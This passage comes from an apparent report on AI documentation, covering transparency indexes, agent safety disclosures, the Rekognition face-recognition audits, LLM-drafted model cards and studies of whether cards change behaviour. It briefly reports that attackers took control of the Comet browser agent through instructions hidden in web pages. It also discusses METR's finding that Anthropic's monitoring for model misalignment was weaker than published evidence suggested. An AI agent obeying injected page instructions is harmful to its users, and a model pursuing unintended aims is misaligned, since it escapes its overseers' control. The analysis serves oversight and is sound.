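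Cooperation with the Index also affects the scores. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the six that did not. Companies could disclose new information in their reports, and those that chose to write one may have been more open anyway. xAI's 14 and IBM's 95 partly reflect how much work each company put into reporting.

The number of companies that submitted reports fell from 14 of the 19 that the researchers contacted in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025. Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that declined. Microsoft has published dozens of Transparency Notes, but by declining it avoided a comparison that someone else designed.

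### Amazon's score

Amazon scored 39 for Nova Premier, the sixth-highest result. Amazon wrote its own report, so the low score did not result from researchers failing to find documents. The table shows the share of indicators Amazon met on selected subjects.

| Subject | Amazon | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for customers to use | 100% | 75% |
| Acceptable use policy | 80% | 69% |
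| Safeguards in the model | 60% | 37% |
| Risks | 40% | 32% |
| How the company acquired its data | 17% | 31% |
| Computing resources | 11% | 26% |
| Basic information about the model | 0% | 38% |
| Who uses the model and for what | 0% | 29% |

Amazon did better than average on subjects that help customers use the model and worse on how it built the model. AWS's service cards have the same strengths and weaknesses.

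The zero for basic information covers four indicators: the model's basic properties, its detailed architecture, any models it derives from, and the time and computing power it needs to answer. To get the point for basic properties, a company must disclose the model's input and output types, size, components and architecture, so a company that omits only the size gets no point. Amazon does tell customers that Nova Premier accepts text, images and video. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists five other companies with the same zero, including Google and OpenAI.

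A customer can probably manage without knowing the architecture, but a business that has tested its product on one version of a model needs to know how long that version will remain available. In 2024, Amazon said it would notify customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025, it said it did not publicly disclose how it handles versions of Nova, although its Bedrock platform labels each model's lifecycle stage.

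### Has disclosure declined?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but much of the fall comes from changes in the Index. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49. Several companies with higher scores had left, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Many became harder to meet. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but now it must say which abilities it specifically trained for. Even the six-point fall therefore reflects both stricter marking and reduced disclosure.

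Comparing answers to the same question across years avoids most of this difficulty, and it shows that some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. However, IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, despite the harder questions. Wan and colleagues have good evidence that several important companies disclosed less, but the 17-point drop exaggerates how much the industry changed.

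### Agents without their own cards

Many companies build agents on another developer's model. The model's system card doesn't show what happens once a company gives the model a browser, a memory and permission to send emails. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

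The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. For 25 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23, the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders. Business agents had the largest share of empty safety fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

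The Index uses "none found" when the researchers could not find any information and "none" when they confirmed that something did not exist. Anyone checking cards should make the same distinction. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 responses they sought contained substantive comments, so some of the empty fields may reflect work that companies did but never published.

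A filled field can still be uninformative. HubSpot, which sells software for marketing and sales, reports that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents. It doesn't publish the method or the results, so customers can't tell whether the agents passed.

The gaps are most worrying for agents that act with little supervision. Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, carries out tasks with few chances for the user to step in. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it. In 2025, security researchers showed that attackers could take control of Comet by hiding instructions in a web page. A card that reported how often such attacks succeeded would have helped users decide whether to give Comet access to their email.

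The counts can change as researchers revise their entries. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reports 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the paper reports 227. Both report four system cards. Researchers who publish a check should date it and keep earlier versions available.

### Why two checks can disagree

xAI came joint last in the Transparency Index, but it was among the leaders in another study from the same month. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models and put xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80%. Their chart also puts Meta at around that level, although it scored 31 in the Index.

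Part of the gap between xAI's two scores may reflect a real improvement. The Index scored Grok 3, while the Atlas reviewed documentation for Grok 4.1, which had a card from November 2025. The two studies also divide their points differently. The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to severe risks and safety tests, 15 to training data and 5 to hardware, software and energy use. A company could disclose nothing about its training data or computing resources and still score 80. In the Index, the same company would lose most of the 34 points for how it built the model.

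The studies also differ in who does the scoring. In the Atlas, a program searches the web for each subject, and three language models then vote on whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat the exercise after every release. However, the paper reports no comparison with human scorers. The Transparency Index reports that its AI agent sometimes returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, and that only an expert could tell the difference.

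An outsider would also struggle to reproduce the Atlas scores exactly, because the paper describes 23 subsections but lists 36. The list is probably the better guide, since its points add up to 100.

The results also depend on which documents are examined. Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, whereas Liang's team had found evaluation sections in 15.4%. The samples came from different years and the methods were different, so these figures do not show a sixfold improvement. The Atlas researchers also counted 947 section names across the documents they studied, and usage information appeared under 97 of them, so a search for a few standard headings would miss much of what developers had written.

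For someone choosing a service, the answers to individual questions are more useful than the total scores or rankings. A hospital might care most about the Atlas's questions on invented facts and privacy, while a publisher worried about copyright would look at the Index's questions on training data.

Providers can also tailor their cards to the scoring. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that a company could concentrate on the subjects worth the most points, though they expect their demand for detail to make this harder. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as evidence that its tests were good. A developer could earn full points by thoroughly describing a badly designed test.

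## Checking whether a card is true and up to date

A card can cover every item on a checklist and still be wrong. The easiest way to look for errors is to compare parts of the card with each other, and the most thorough is to examine the provider's internal records. In between, an outsider can repeat a test through the public service, or the provider can pay a laboratory to run one.

### Four levels of checking

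| Check | What the checker needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency within the card | The card | Contradictions, arithmetic slips, mislabelled results | A false figure that fits everything around it |
| Repeat test through the public service | An account and labelled test data | Large errors in the figures, poor results for a group | Rare failures and their causes |
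| Test by an auditor the provider pays | A contract with the provider | Invented or badly measured figures | Anything outside the contract |
| Outside audit with internal access | Logs, unpublished results, staff to question | Undisclosed failures, weak internal controls | Evidence the provider holds back |

The service card for Textract AnalyzeID, which reads identity documents, can be checked for consistency. AWS tested the service on driver's licences from all 50 states and scored it by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). The lowest score for any state was 95%, while the lowest for any group defined by age, veteran status or length of last name was 99%. Both figures could be right, even though everyone in the weakest state also belongs to an age group. If each state supplied about 2% of the licences, one state at 95% would lower an age group's score by only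 about a tenth of a percentage point. Only a new test could show whether the figures are right.

A repeat test rarely gives the same result as the original, so the checker has to decide how large a difference matters. Suppose a provider reports that its service misses 1% of matches, but in a customer's test it misses 12 out of 400. If the true rate were 1%, a result that bad would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The card may be wrong, but the service may also have changed, or the customer's images may be harder. The customer can help separate these explanations by testing first on images like the ones the provider describes, then on harder ones.

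A paid laboratory can use images that the provider has never seen, and it has a reputation to protect. But the provider usually chooses the product and the test conditions, and decides whether to publish the result. iBeta's test of Rekognition, for example, used only sharp, well-lit photographs. Written testimony to the House Oversight Committee warned that weak standards could lead to "checkbox certification", in which vendors call a product safe and fair without considering how customers will use it.

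### The tests of face recognition services

The best-documented case of outsiders checking a provider's claims concerns Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon did not publish a service card for it until November 2022, so the dispute in 2018 and 2019 was about its documentation, default settings and public statements.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, the maker of Face++, that guesses people's gender from photos. In two existing sets of test images, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type.

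The highest error rate was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women. No company's program was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The portraits had even lighting and showed people facing the camera, so the programs might have done worse on ordinary photographs.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition's face matching, which is a different task. Snow (2018) explains in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with someone in the database.

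Searching 25,000 photographs for each of 535 members takes about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members had one false match, the false match rate was about two per million comparisons, which is a true non-match rate of 99.9998%. That rate would look excellent in a card, even though the search matched about one member in 19 to someone else's mugshot.

People of colour made up about 11 of the 28 false matches, or nearly 40%, but only 20% of Congress. If false matches fell on members at random, a share that high would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The service may have been less accurate for people of colour. The database could also explain some of the difference, because if it included many people of colour, it would contain more lookalikes for members of colour.

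In *Actionable Auditing*, the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the three companies' updated software on 21 August 2018. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, neither of which the first audit had covered.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best groups, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
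|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Darker-skinned women had the highest error rate at every company in both years. The best group's rate was always below 1%, so each gap between the best and worst groups is within a percentage point of the rate for darker-skinned women. Among the three companies in the first audit, the rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 points (at IBM, from 34.7% to 17.0%) and 30.4 points. The rate for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points because it was already close to zero.

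Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The portraits included about 271 darker-skinned women, so the 95% confidence interval for their error rate is roughly 26% to 37%. For the roughly 385 lighter-skinned men, the rule of three means the true error rate could have been as high as 0.8%. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. The figures may understate the gap, because the researchers left out any face that a program failed to detect, and Buolamwini's experience suggests that such failures are more common for darker skin.

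### Which of Amazon's replies hold

Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low. In a statement printed in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, the company called 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and said it advised police to use at least 95%. The next day it recommended 99% for police, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

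Later evidence supports Amazon on the technical point. In 2020 the consumer research company Comparitech ran a similar test, described in Biometric Update's *Facial biometrics study suggests Amazon performance unchanged as Microsoft launches antibias tool*. At the default threshold of 80, Rekognition wrongly matched 32 of 530 members of Congress and 73 of 1,429 British lawmakers. At 90 there were 12 false matches, half of them people of colour, and at 95 there were none. The true rate of false matches at 95 could still have been as high as about 0.15%, given that only 1,959 people were tested, but that is far below the 5% or 6% at the default.

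The reply was much weaker as a defence of how customers used Rekognition. The ACLU had used Amazon's own default threshold of 80. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* also cites a 2017 blog post in which Amazon and the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon explained how to search arrest photographs using a threshold of 85.

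In early 2019, the same office was the only police customer that Amazon had acknowledged. The office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." Deputies saw five possible matches for each search and no confidence scores, according to a Washington Post investigation covered by Business Insider.

The sheriff's office used no threshold because it treated the results as leads for investigators, who were not allowed to take enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. But someone who reads that police should use 99% would not expect a police force to use no threshold. Amazon told Gizmodo that using a lower threshold was not irresponsible. *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight, records that Amazon later published guidelines telling police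 always to use 99% when identifying people or when civil liberties were at stake.

Amazon answered the follow-up audit in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. It objected mainly that Raji and Buolamwini had tested face analysis, which estimates characteristics such as gender, rather than face matching. The two features use different technology and training data, so an error rate measured for one doesn't apply to the other. In *Note to Press* (2019), ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, made the same complaint about news coverage of the study.

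This objection is valid against anyone who used the 31.4% to estimate how often police would get a false match, but it does not refute the result itself, because Amazon also sold gender classification. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) told Congress that face matching belongs to a wider family of technologies that all need oversight, since police could profile people with software that estimates skin type or gender.

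In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face matching algorithms and found that false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times higher than for white faces. The tests provide no figure for Rekognition, which AWS said nobody could download for testing outside its cloud.

AWS also objected that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold. The researchers had counted whichever gender the program rated as more likely, as a developer who set no threshold would do. The only threshold AWS recommended in its reply was 99%, for police face matching, which the researchers had not tested.

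A confidence threshold can greatly change the result of a gender test. IBM rebuilt the *Gender Shades* test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident. Ignoring doubtful answers can be sensible, but a provider that does this should report how many faces it left out.

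AWS's objection that the audit tested an old version was stronger. AWS had updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the test and two months before the results came out, so the audit could not show how well the current version worked. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new version, because some keep using old ones.

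The company's own evidence was harder to assess because AWS published neither its test images nor the error rates. AWS said it had tested the new version on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. A test of that size would easily reveal a gap of 31 points, so the update may have solved most of the problem. But ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type, which varies a great deal within each group.

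AWS also reported no false matches when it compared parliamentary photographs with a million other faces at a threshold of 99. This supports its advice on thresholds, but AWS did not report how many correct matches that threshold would have missed.

About 45 researchers, including a former principal scientist at AWS, signed an open letter accusing the company of misrepresenting the technical details, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. A dated card listing the version, the threshold and the number of errors in each group would have settled several of these arguments, or at least given both sides the same figures.

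### Whether the audits caused the improvement

There is fairly strong evidence that *Gender Shades* led Microsoft, IBM and Megvii to improve their software. The researchers sent the companies their paper on 19 December 2017, with the names removed, and the press reported the results in February. IBM released an update 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. The software improved most for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results in the audit. IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates.

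The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems that companies improve when auditors name them. Raji and Buolamwini found that these two companies performed in 2018 about as well as the other three had in 2017. But nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. Amazon's November update came four months after the ACLU published its test, so outside pressure may have contributed to it too.

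Naming several competitors at once probably helped, since a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals at the next test. Raji and Buolamwini also withheld the portraits from the companies between the two audits, so no company could train its software on them. But the first paper described the portraits well enough for a company to build a similar set, as IBM did, so some of the improvement may not extend to other kinds of photograph. NIST's results also illustrate that a company can fix gender classification and still have a serious problem with face matching.

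The pressure to improve can also cause harm. IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces to address the weaknesses the audit had exposed, but it took the photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to be in a face recognition dataset. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that well-intentioned audits can harm the people they are meant to protect.

### What internal access adds

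These testers could see only the outputs of Rekognition and its competitors. METR's review of part of an Anthropic risk report, published on 20 October 2026, shows what an auditor can learn from non-public material. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

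METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A review based only on published documents, such as CAISS's review of Anthropic's system card, could not have discovered this.

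Internal access has limits as well. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Readers cannot inspect the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's judgement, which makes it important that METR could publish its criticisms.

If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough, as METR argues, a more capable model could raise the risk even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same. METR's conclusion therefore may not apply to Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which Anthropic has released since July.

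### When a card goes out of date

Cards for much simpler services can go out of date too. A copy of the AnalyzeID card saved in July 2026 still applied to the release that was current on 7 November 2022. AWS promises that the card "will evolve" as the service does. AWS may have kept this promise if it hasn't changed the service in a way that affects the results. But the card has no revision history, so a customer can't tell from it whether the test scores describe the current service.

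Some of the wording is out of date. AWS states that AnalyzeID supports documents issued "in the last fifteen years (2007)". That was correct in 2022, but fifteen years before July 2026 was 2011. The discrepancy is mostly harmless. AWS says American passports last at most ten years and driver's licences at most twelve, so either date covers every unexpired document.

New licence designs are a bigger concern. According to the card, states redesign their licences about every five years. If the redesigns are evenly spread, about 37 of the 50 states would have introduced a new design between November 2022 and July 2026. The lowest score for any state, 95%, came from licences that existed when AWS ran its test, and AnalyzeID could do better or worse on the new ones. A card can therefore become inaccurate even if the provider doesn't change the service.

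AWS has probably edited the page since 2022. Its glossary defines safety and controllability, which the first service cards did not cover. A reader who noticed a recent edit might assume the test results were recent too. To prevent this, a card should give separate dates for the release it covers, the tests, and the last check that the text was still correct.

Customers can also watch for changes themselves. A business that uses AnalyzeID could keep 200 labelled images and run them through the service every month. If the same images produce different output, AWS has probably changed something, and the business should repeat its full tests. This works less well for generative models, which can give different answers to the same prompt, so the customer would have to compare error rates over many prompts.

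### When to revise a card

A provider should decide in advance what will trigger a revision, because a promise to keep a card current is easy to put off. Reasonable triggers include:

- a new model or version behind the service
- a change to a default setting, a recommended threshold or a safeguard
- support for a new kind of input, or a change in the inputs customers send, such as a redesigned licence
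- a new test result outside the uncertainty range in the card
- an audit, complaint or incident that reveals a failure the card does not mention
- a change to contract terms that the card describes
- twelve months without a review

A small change may need only an added sentence and a new date on the card. A new model needs new tests, because the old figures are for a model that customers no longer receive. If the provider reviews the card and finds nothing to change, it should add the date of the review, so that readers can tell the card from one that nobody has checked.

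When a provider changes its advice, it also needs to update every document that repeats it. Between June 2017 and July 2018, someone looking for the right Rekognition threshold for police could have found 80, 85, 95 or 99, depending on whether they looked at the default setting, a blog post or one of two public statements. A provider can avoid this by keeping the current figure in the card and linking to it from other documents. It should also keep old versions of the card available, since a customer or an affected person may need to know what the provider recommended when a disputed match happened.

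### Cards drafted by language models

Providers could update cards more often if language models did some of the writing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested this approach on 48 models from Hugging Face, using two tools. MCTidy rearranges an existing card to fit the standard template, and MCGenie writes a new card from the model's files and any accompanying research paper.

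Rearranging was the easier job. The researchers broke each original card into a checklist of facts, typically 69, and looked for each one in the new version. The median card lost 4.5% of its facts, or about three, and only 1.9% of the sections contained something in the wrong place. That is good enough for a first draft, but the missing facts could include the warning a customer most needs.

When MCGenie wrote cards from scratch, 26 of the 48 (54%) were entirely correct. Most of the others had errors in only one section, usually because the cited source did not support the statement or the language model had speculated. The drafts resembled the human-written cards least in sections that required interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations. Research papers were by far the most useful source, while configuration files made little difference.

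Ordinary models would probably be harder. Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular models and kept only those with long, detailed cards in English. These models tend to have plenty of other documentation for a language model to draw on, whereas a model with no card may have no paper either. But MCTidy used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which is now several generations old, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

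*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, with 2,541 cases covering both model and dataset cards. Each case links a research paper to its code and its Hugging Face page. A language model writes a card from the paper alone, and the researchers compare it with a reference card based on all three sources. They found that systems that filled in more of the card were also more likely to include claims the paper did not support.

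They measure completeness as the share of the reference card's fields that the new card also fills. A language model can raise that score by writing something plausible in every field, whether or not it is true. The reference cards are also imperfect because language models drafted and edited them. Two human judges gave them average scores between 3.7 and 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.0 and 3.7 for unedited drafts.

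The ethical considerations section was a particular problem. Three language models drafted it separately and gave very similar answers, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to a lack of evidence in the sources. Agreement between models is therefore a poor sign that a section is correct. If a developer never tested its model on older people, no language model can work out the error rate for them from the paper, and the draft should state that the developer did not measure it.

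A provider can reasonably use a language model to collect version numbers, list changes since the last release and organize the material. Someone who knows the system should then check every figure against the original test results and write the limitations themselves. At the accuracy Toma and colleagues measured, if a company published 1,000 generated cards unchecked, about 460 would contain at least one error.

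## Testing whether cards change what people do

A card can be public, complete and accurate and still make no difference. When a provider warns that its face-matching service does badly on blurry images, the warning helps only if a customer buys a better camera, chooses another service or decides not to use face matching. A card could change what people do in four main ways.

| Route | Example | What would show that it works |
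|---|---|---|
| Authors notice problems while writing | A developer realises that nobody tested the service on older people, and tests it | Tests and fixes that happen more often when developers write cards |
| Customers choose or configure differently | A bank raises its threshold after reading the error rates | Better choices and settings among customers who received a card |
| Managers block or delay a release | An executive postpones a launch because of poor results for one group | Release decisions that changed because of a card |
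| Outsiders apply pressure | A journalist reports a weakness and the provider fixes it | Faster improvement than in similar services without cards |

A card's effect is easy to confuse with that of the tests behind it. An executive who postpones a launch over a high error rate could have done the same after reading an internal spreadsheet. The card made a difference if it led someone to run the test or brought the result to someone who would not otherwise have seen it.

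### Many proposals, few tests

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 empirical studies of documentation, with eight publications counted in both groups. Most of the proposals had barely been tried. For 26 of the 37, someone had only filled in a sample document, which shows that the form can be completed but not that it helps anyone. Four had no evaluation. Of the empirical studies, 11 took place in controlled research settings and seven in real workplaces.

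In their review, Winecoff and Bogen describe four ways documentation could improve how organisations govern AI. It could inform the people who use a system, help teams discuss risks, prompt ethical reflection, and make development more careful. They found some evidence for the first three. Interactive documents helped non-technical readers understand models, documentation helped teams discuss difficult choices about data, and some engineers noticed more ethical problems when they had a document to read. The case that documentation makes development more careful rested more on what practitioners and the inventors of the formats expected. Winecoff and Bogen call the evidence directly linking documentation to better governance "limited".

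There is better evidence about the obstacles to writing documentation. Companies rarely make it a priority unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it, and writing it does little for an employee's chances of promotion. People in a hurry copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions blank. The developer who writes a card is often not the one who benefits, because someone at another company uses it.

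### What developers do when they write one

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would make developers think ahead about how their models might fail. To encourage this, Bhat and colleagues, whose survey found little about ethics in published cards, built DocML, a tool that adds a panel to the notebook software in which data scientists write and run code. The panel shows the standard sections of a model card, explains what belongs in each and links to good examples. It also connects sections of the card to the code they describe, and warns about empty sections before exporting the card.

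Sixteen people who had built and shared models before took part in a test of DocML. Eight used the tool and eight used the ordinary notebook. Everyone learned about model cards beforehand and received a notebook with a poor, incomplete card. They then did two tasks of about 20 minutes each, first choosing between two models and then building a new one, and updated the card both times.

Three of the eight people with DocML added material on ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, while nobody in the other group did. If the tool had no effect, all three would be in the DocML group 10% of the time by chance. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. Without that person, the result is two out of seven against none out of eight, which would happen by chance 20% of the time.

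DocML did not help people find mistakes. The researchers had planted three contradictions between the card and the notebook, so each group of eight people had 24 chances to correct one. The DocML group corrected nine and the other group ten. The tool was better at preventing new contradictions. In the first task, six people without it corrected the card but left the old information in the notebook, compared with two in the DocML group.

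Both groups worked on cards, so the experiment compares two ways of writing them and can't show what happens when developers write none. The researchers also compared the documents that the groups produced, not the models. Disclosing that a model uses race as an input gives readers useful information but doesn't change the model's inputs.

Interviews give some reason to doubt that documentation questions alone make people reflect. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger and colleagues had 14 practitioners at one large technology company answer questions from "Datasheets for Datasets". Drawing on this work, Winecoff and Bogen warn that people without training in responsible AI may not connect such questions with ethical risks. In another study Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, developers misunderstood how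 bias could arise in their work and wrote that bias was not relevant.

A more demanding process may work better. Shen and colleagues developed a toolkit to help people with different interests in a model discuss its trade-offs together. They tried it with Wikipedia communities, and Winecoff and Bogen report that it led to more informed decisions about design and deployment. The discussion may have mattered more than the resulting document.

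How much of a card a company should automate depends on whether the main benefit comes from reading the card or from writing it. A card drafted by a language model can inform a customer as well as one written by hand, provided someone checks it. But if the main benefit comes from making developers think about awkward questions, automating the answers removes that benefit. Some experts cited in the review recommend writing documentation by hand for this reason, even where software could do it.

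### Engineers who read a datasheet

The most informative experiment on noticing ethical problems tested readers. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a project for an imaginary chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect faces in its shops, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 photographs as a sample of the training data. Boyd had deliberately skewed the sample towards men and light-skinned people, so about 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white.

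Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet about the photographs. Everyone worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions about their plans and ending by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
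| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The engineer who never raised an issue was also the only one who did not open the datasheet.

Seven out of 11 is a much higher share than four out of 12, but the groups were small. If the datasheet made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 15% of the time. A new experiment would need about 80 engineers for a good chance of confirming an effect of this size. The timing may also have influenced the results. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers in both groups were probably more alert than usual to problems with race and policing.

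The datasheet stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people in them might not have agreed to their use, so some of the engineers may have repeated what they had read. That still counts in favour of datasheets, because they are meant to tell readers about such problems. Boyd had worried that nobody would read the datasheet, but ten of the 11 did, although three first complained about its length and put it aside.

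One engineer read the datasheet in order and jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task before reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it. The answer was no, and the engineer reported having "other thoughts here beyond the immediate task at hand". The "no" got the engineer's attention, so a company that deletes questions it can answer only with "no" might remove information that would make readers think about such effects.

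Noticing a problem did not reliably lead to a good solution. All four engineers who considered replacing the photographs had a datasheet, but the one who considered stopping the project did not. Another engineer without a datasheet planned to darken the skin in existing photographs to make the data look more diverse. An engineer with a datasheet had the same idea but dropped it after realising that facial features differ too. Nobody built the system, so the experiment can't show which group's system would have treated shoppers better.

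When Boyd asked directly in the interviews, every engineer but one could name at least one ethical issue. A manager who asks the same question at a project meeting might get much of the benefit of a datasheet with much less work, at least at first. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people who see the same question on every form may get into the habit of answering no.

### Cards and downloads

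Liang and colleagues ran the largest experiment on whether cards affect users' choices. They selected 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, each with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team added 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

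The researchers compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after it received its card. Downloads were also changing across the whole site. To avoid crediting the cards with growth that would have happened anyway, the researchers also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

Their method is called difference-in-differences. It measures the change in the models that received cards and subtracts the change in the others, which are the controls. The researchers first divided each model's downloads by its own average from before the experiment, so that a very popular model would not dominate the result. They then fitted this equation:

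*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*P* + *b*₃*TP*

*Y* is a model's adjusted downloads. *T* is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for controls, and *P* is 1 for the weeks after the cards were added and 0 for the weeks before. Adjusted downloads therefore change by *b*₂ for the controls and by *b*₂ + *b*₃ for the models that received cards. The difference, *b*₃, is the estimated effect of the cards.

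In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and by 2.4% for the controls, so the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for the models with new cards (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the controls.

Chance does not easily explain the difference between the two batches. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the first batch because fewer people were looking for models. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads. A holiday would also have reduced downloads of the controls, but these rose slightly in the first batch.

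The batches are also hard to combine into one figure. A simple average over all 42 models gives a rise of about 12%, before subtracting any change in the controls. Researchers often give more weight to results with narrower intervals, and doing so here lowers the estimate to about 3%. The experiment is therefore some evidence that a card can attract users, but it doesn't show whether the typical effect is large or close to zero.

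Even a large and certain increase in downloads would be weak evidence about safety, because one purpose of a card is to turn away people whose plans don't suit the model. Downloads rise by 20 if a new card attracts 50 suitable users and puts off 30 unsuitable ones, but also if it attracts 20 people who never read the section on limitations. A very good warning could reduce downloads. A card may also make a model easier to find, which Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often name as one of the greatest benefits of documentation.

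A better study would examine what people did with a model after downloading it. Researchers could contact users of models with and without detailed cards, and count how many in each group were using a model for something its developer had ruled out. The download figures are still useful for persuading developers to spend 40 minutes on a card, since a card may bring them more users.

### Whether customers understand what they read

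A customer has to understand a card before it can affect a decision. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed a standard model card to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand it or know what to do with the information. Several blamed the technical language, and one said even students needed a "cheat sheet" for terms such as precision and recall.

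The researchers then built an interactive card for a model that judges whether text is positive or negative. Readers could type in their own sentences, disagree with the model's answers, upload data and see how well the model worked for different groups. The card showed a warning when a group was too small for its result to be reliable.

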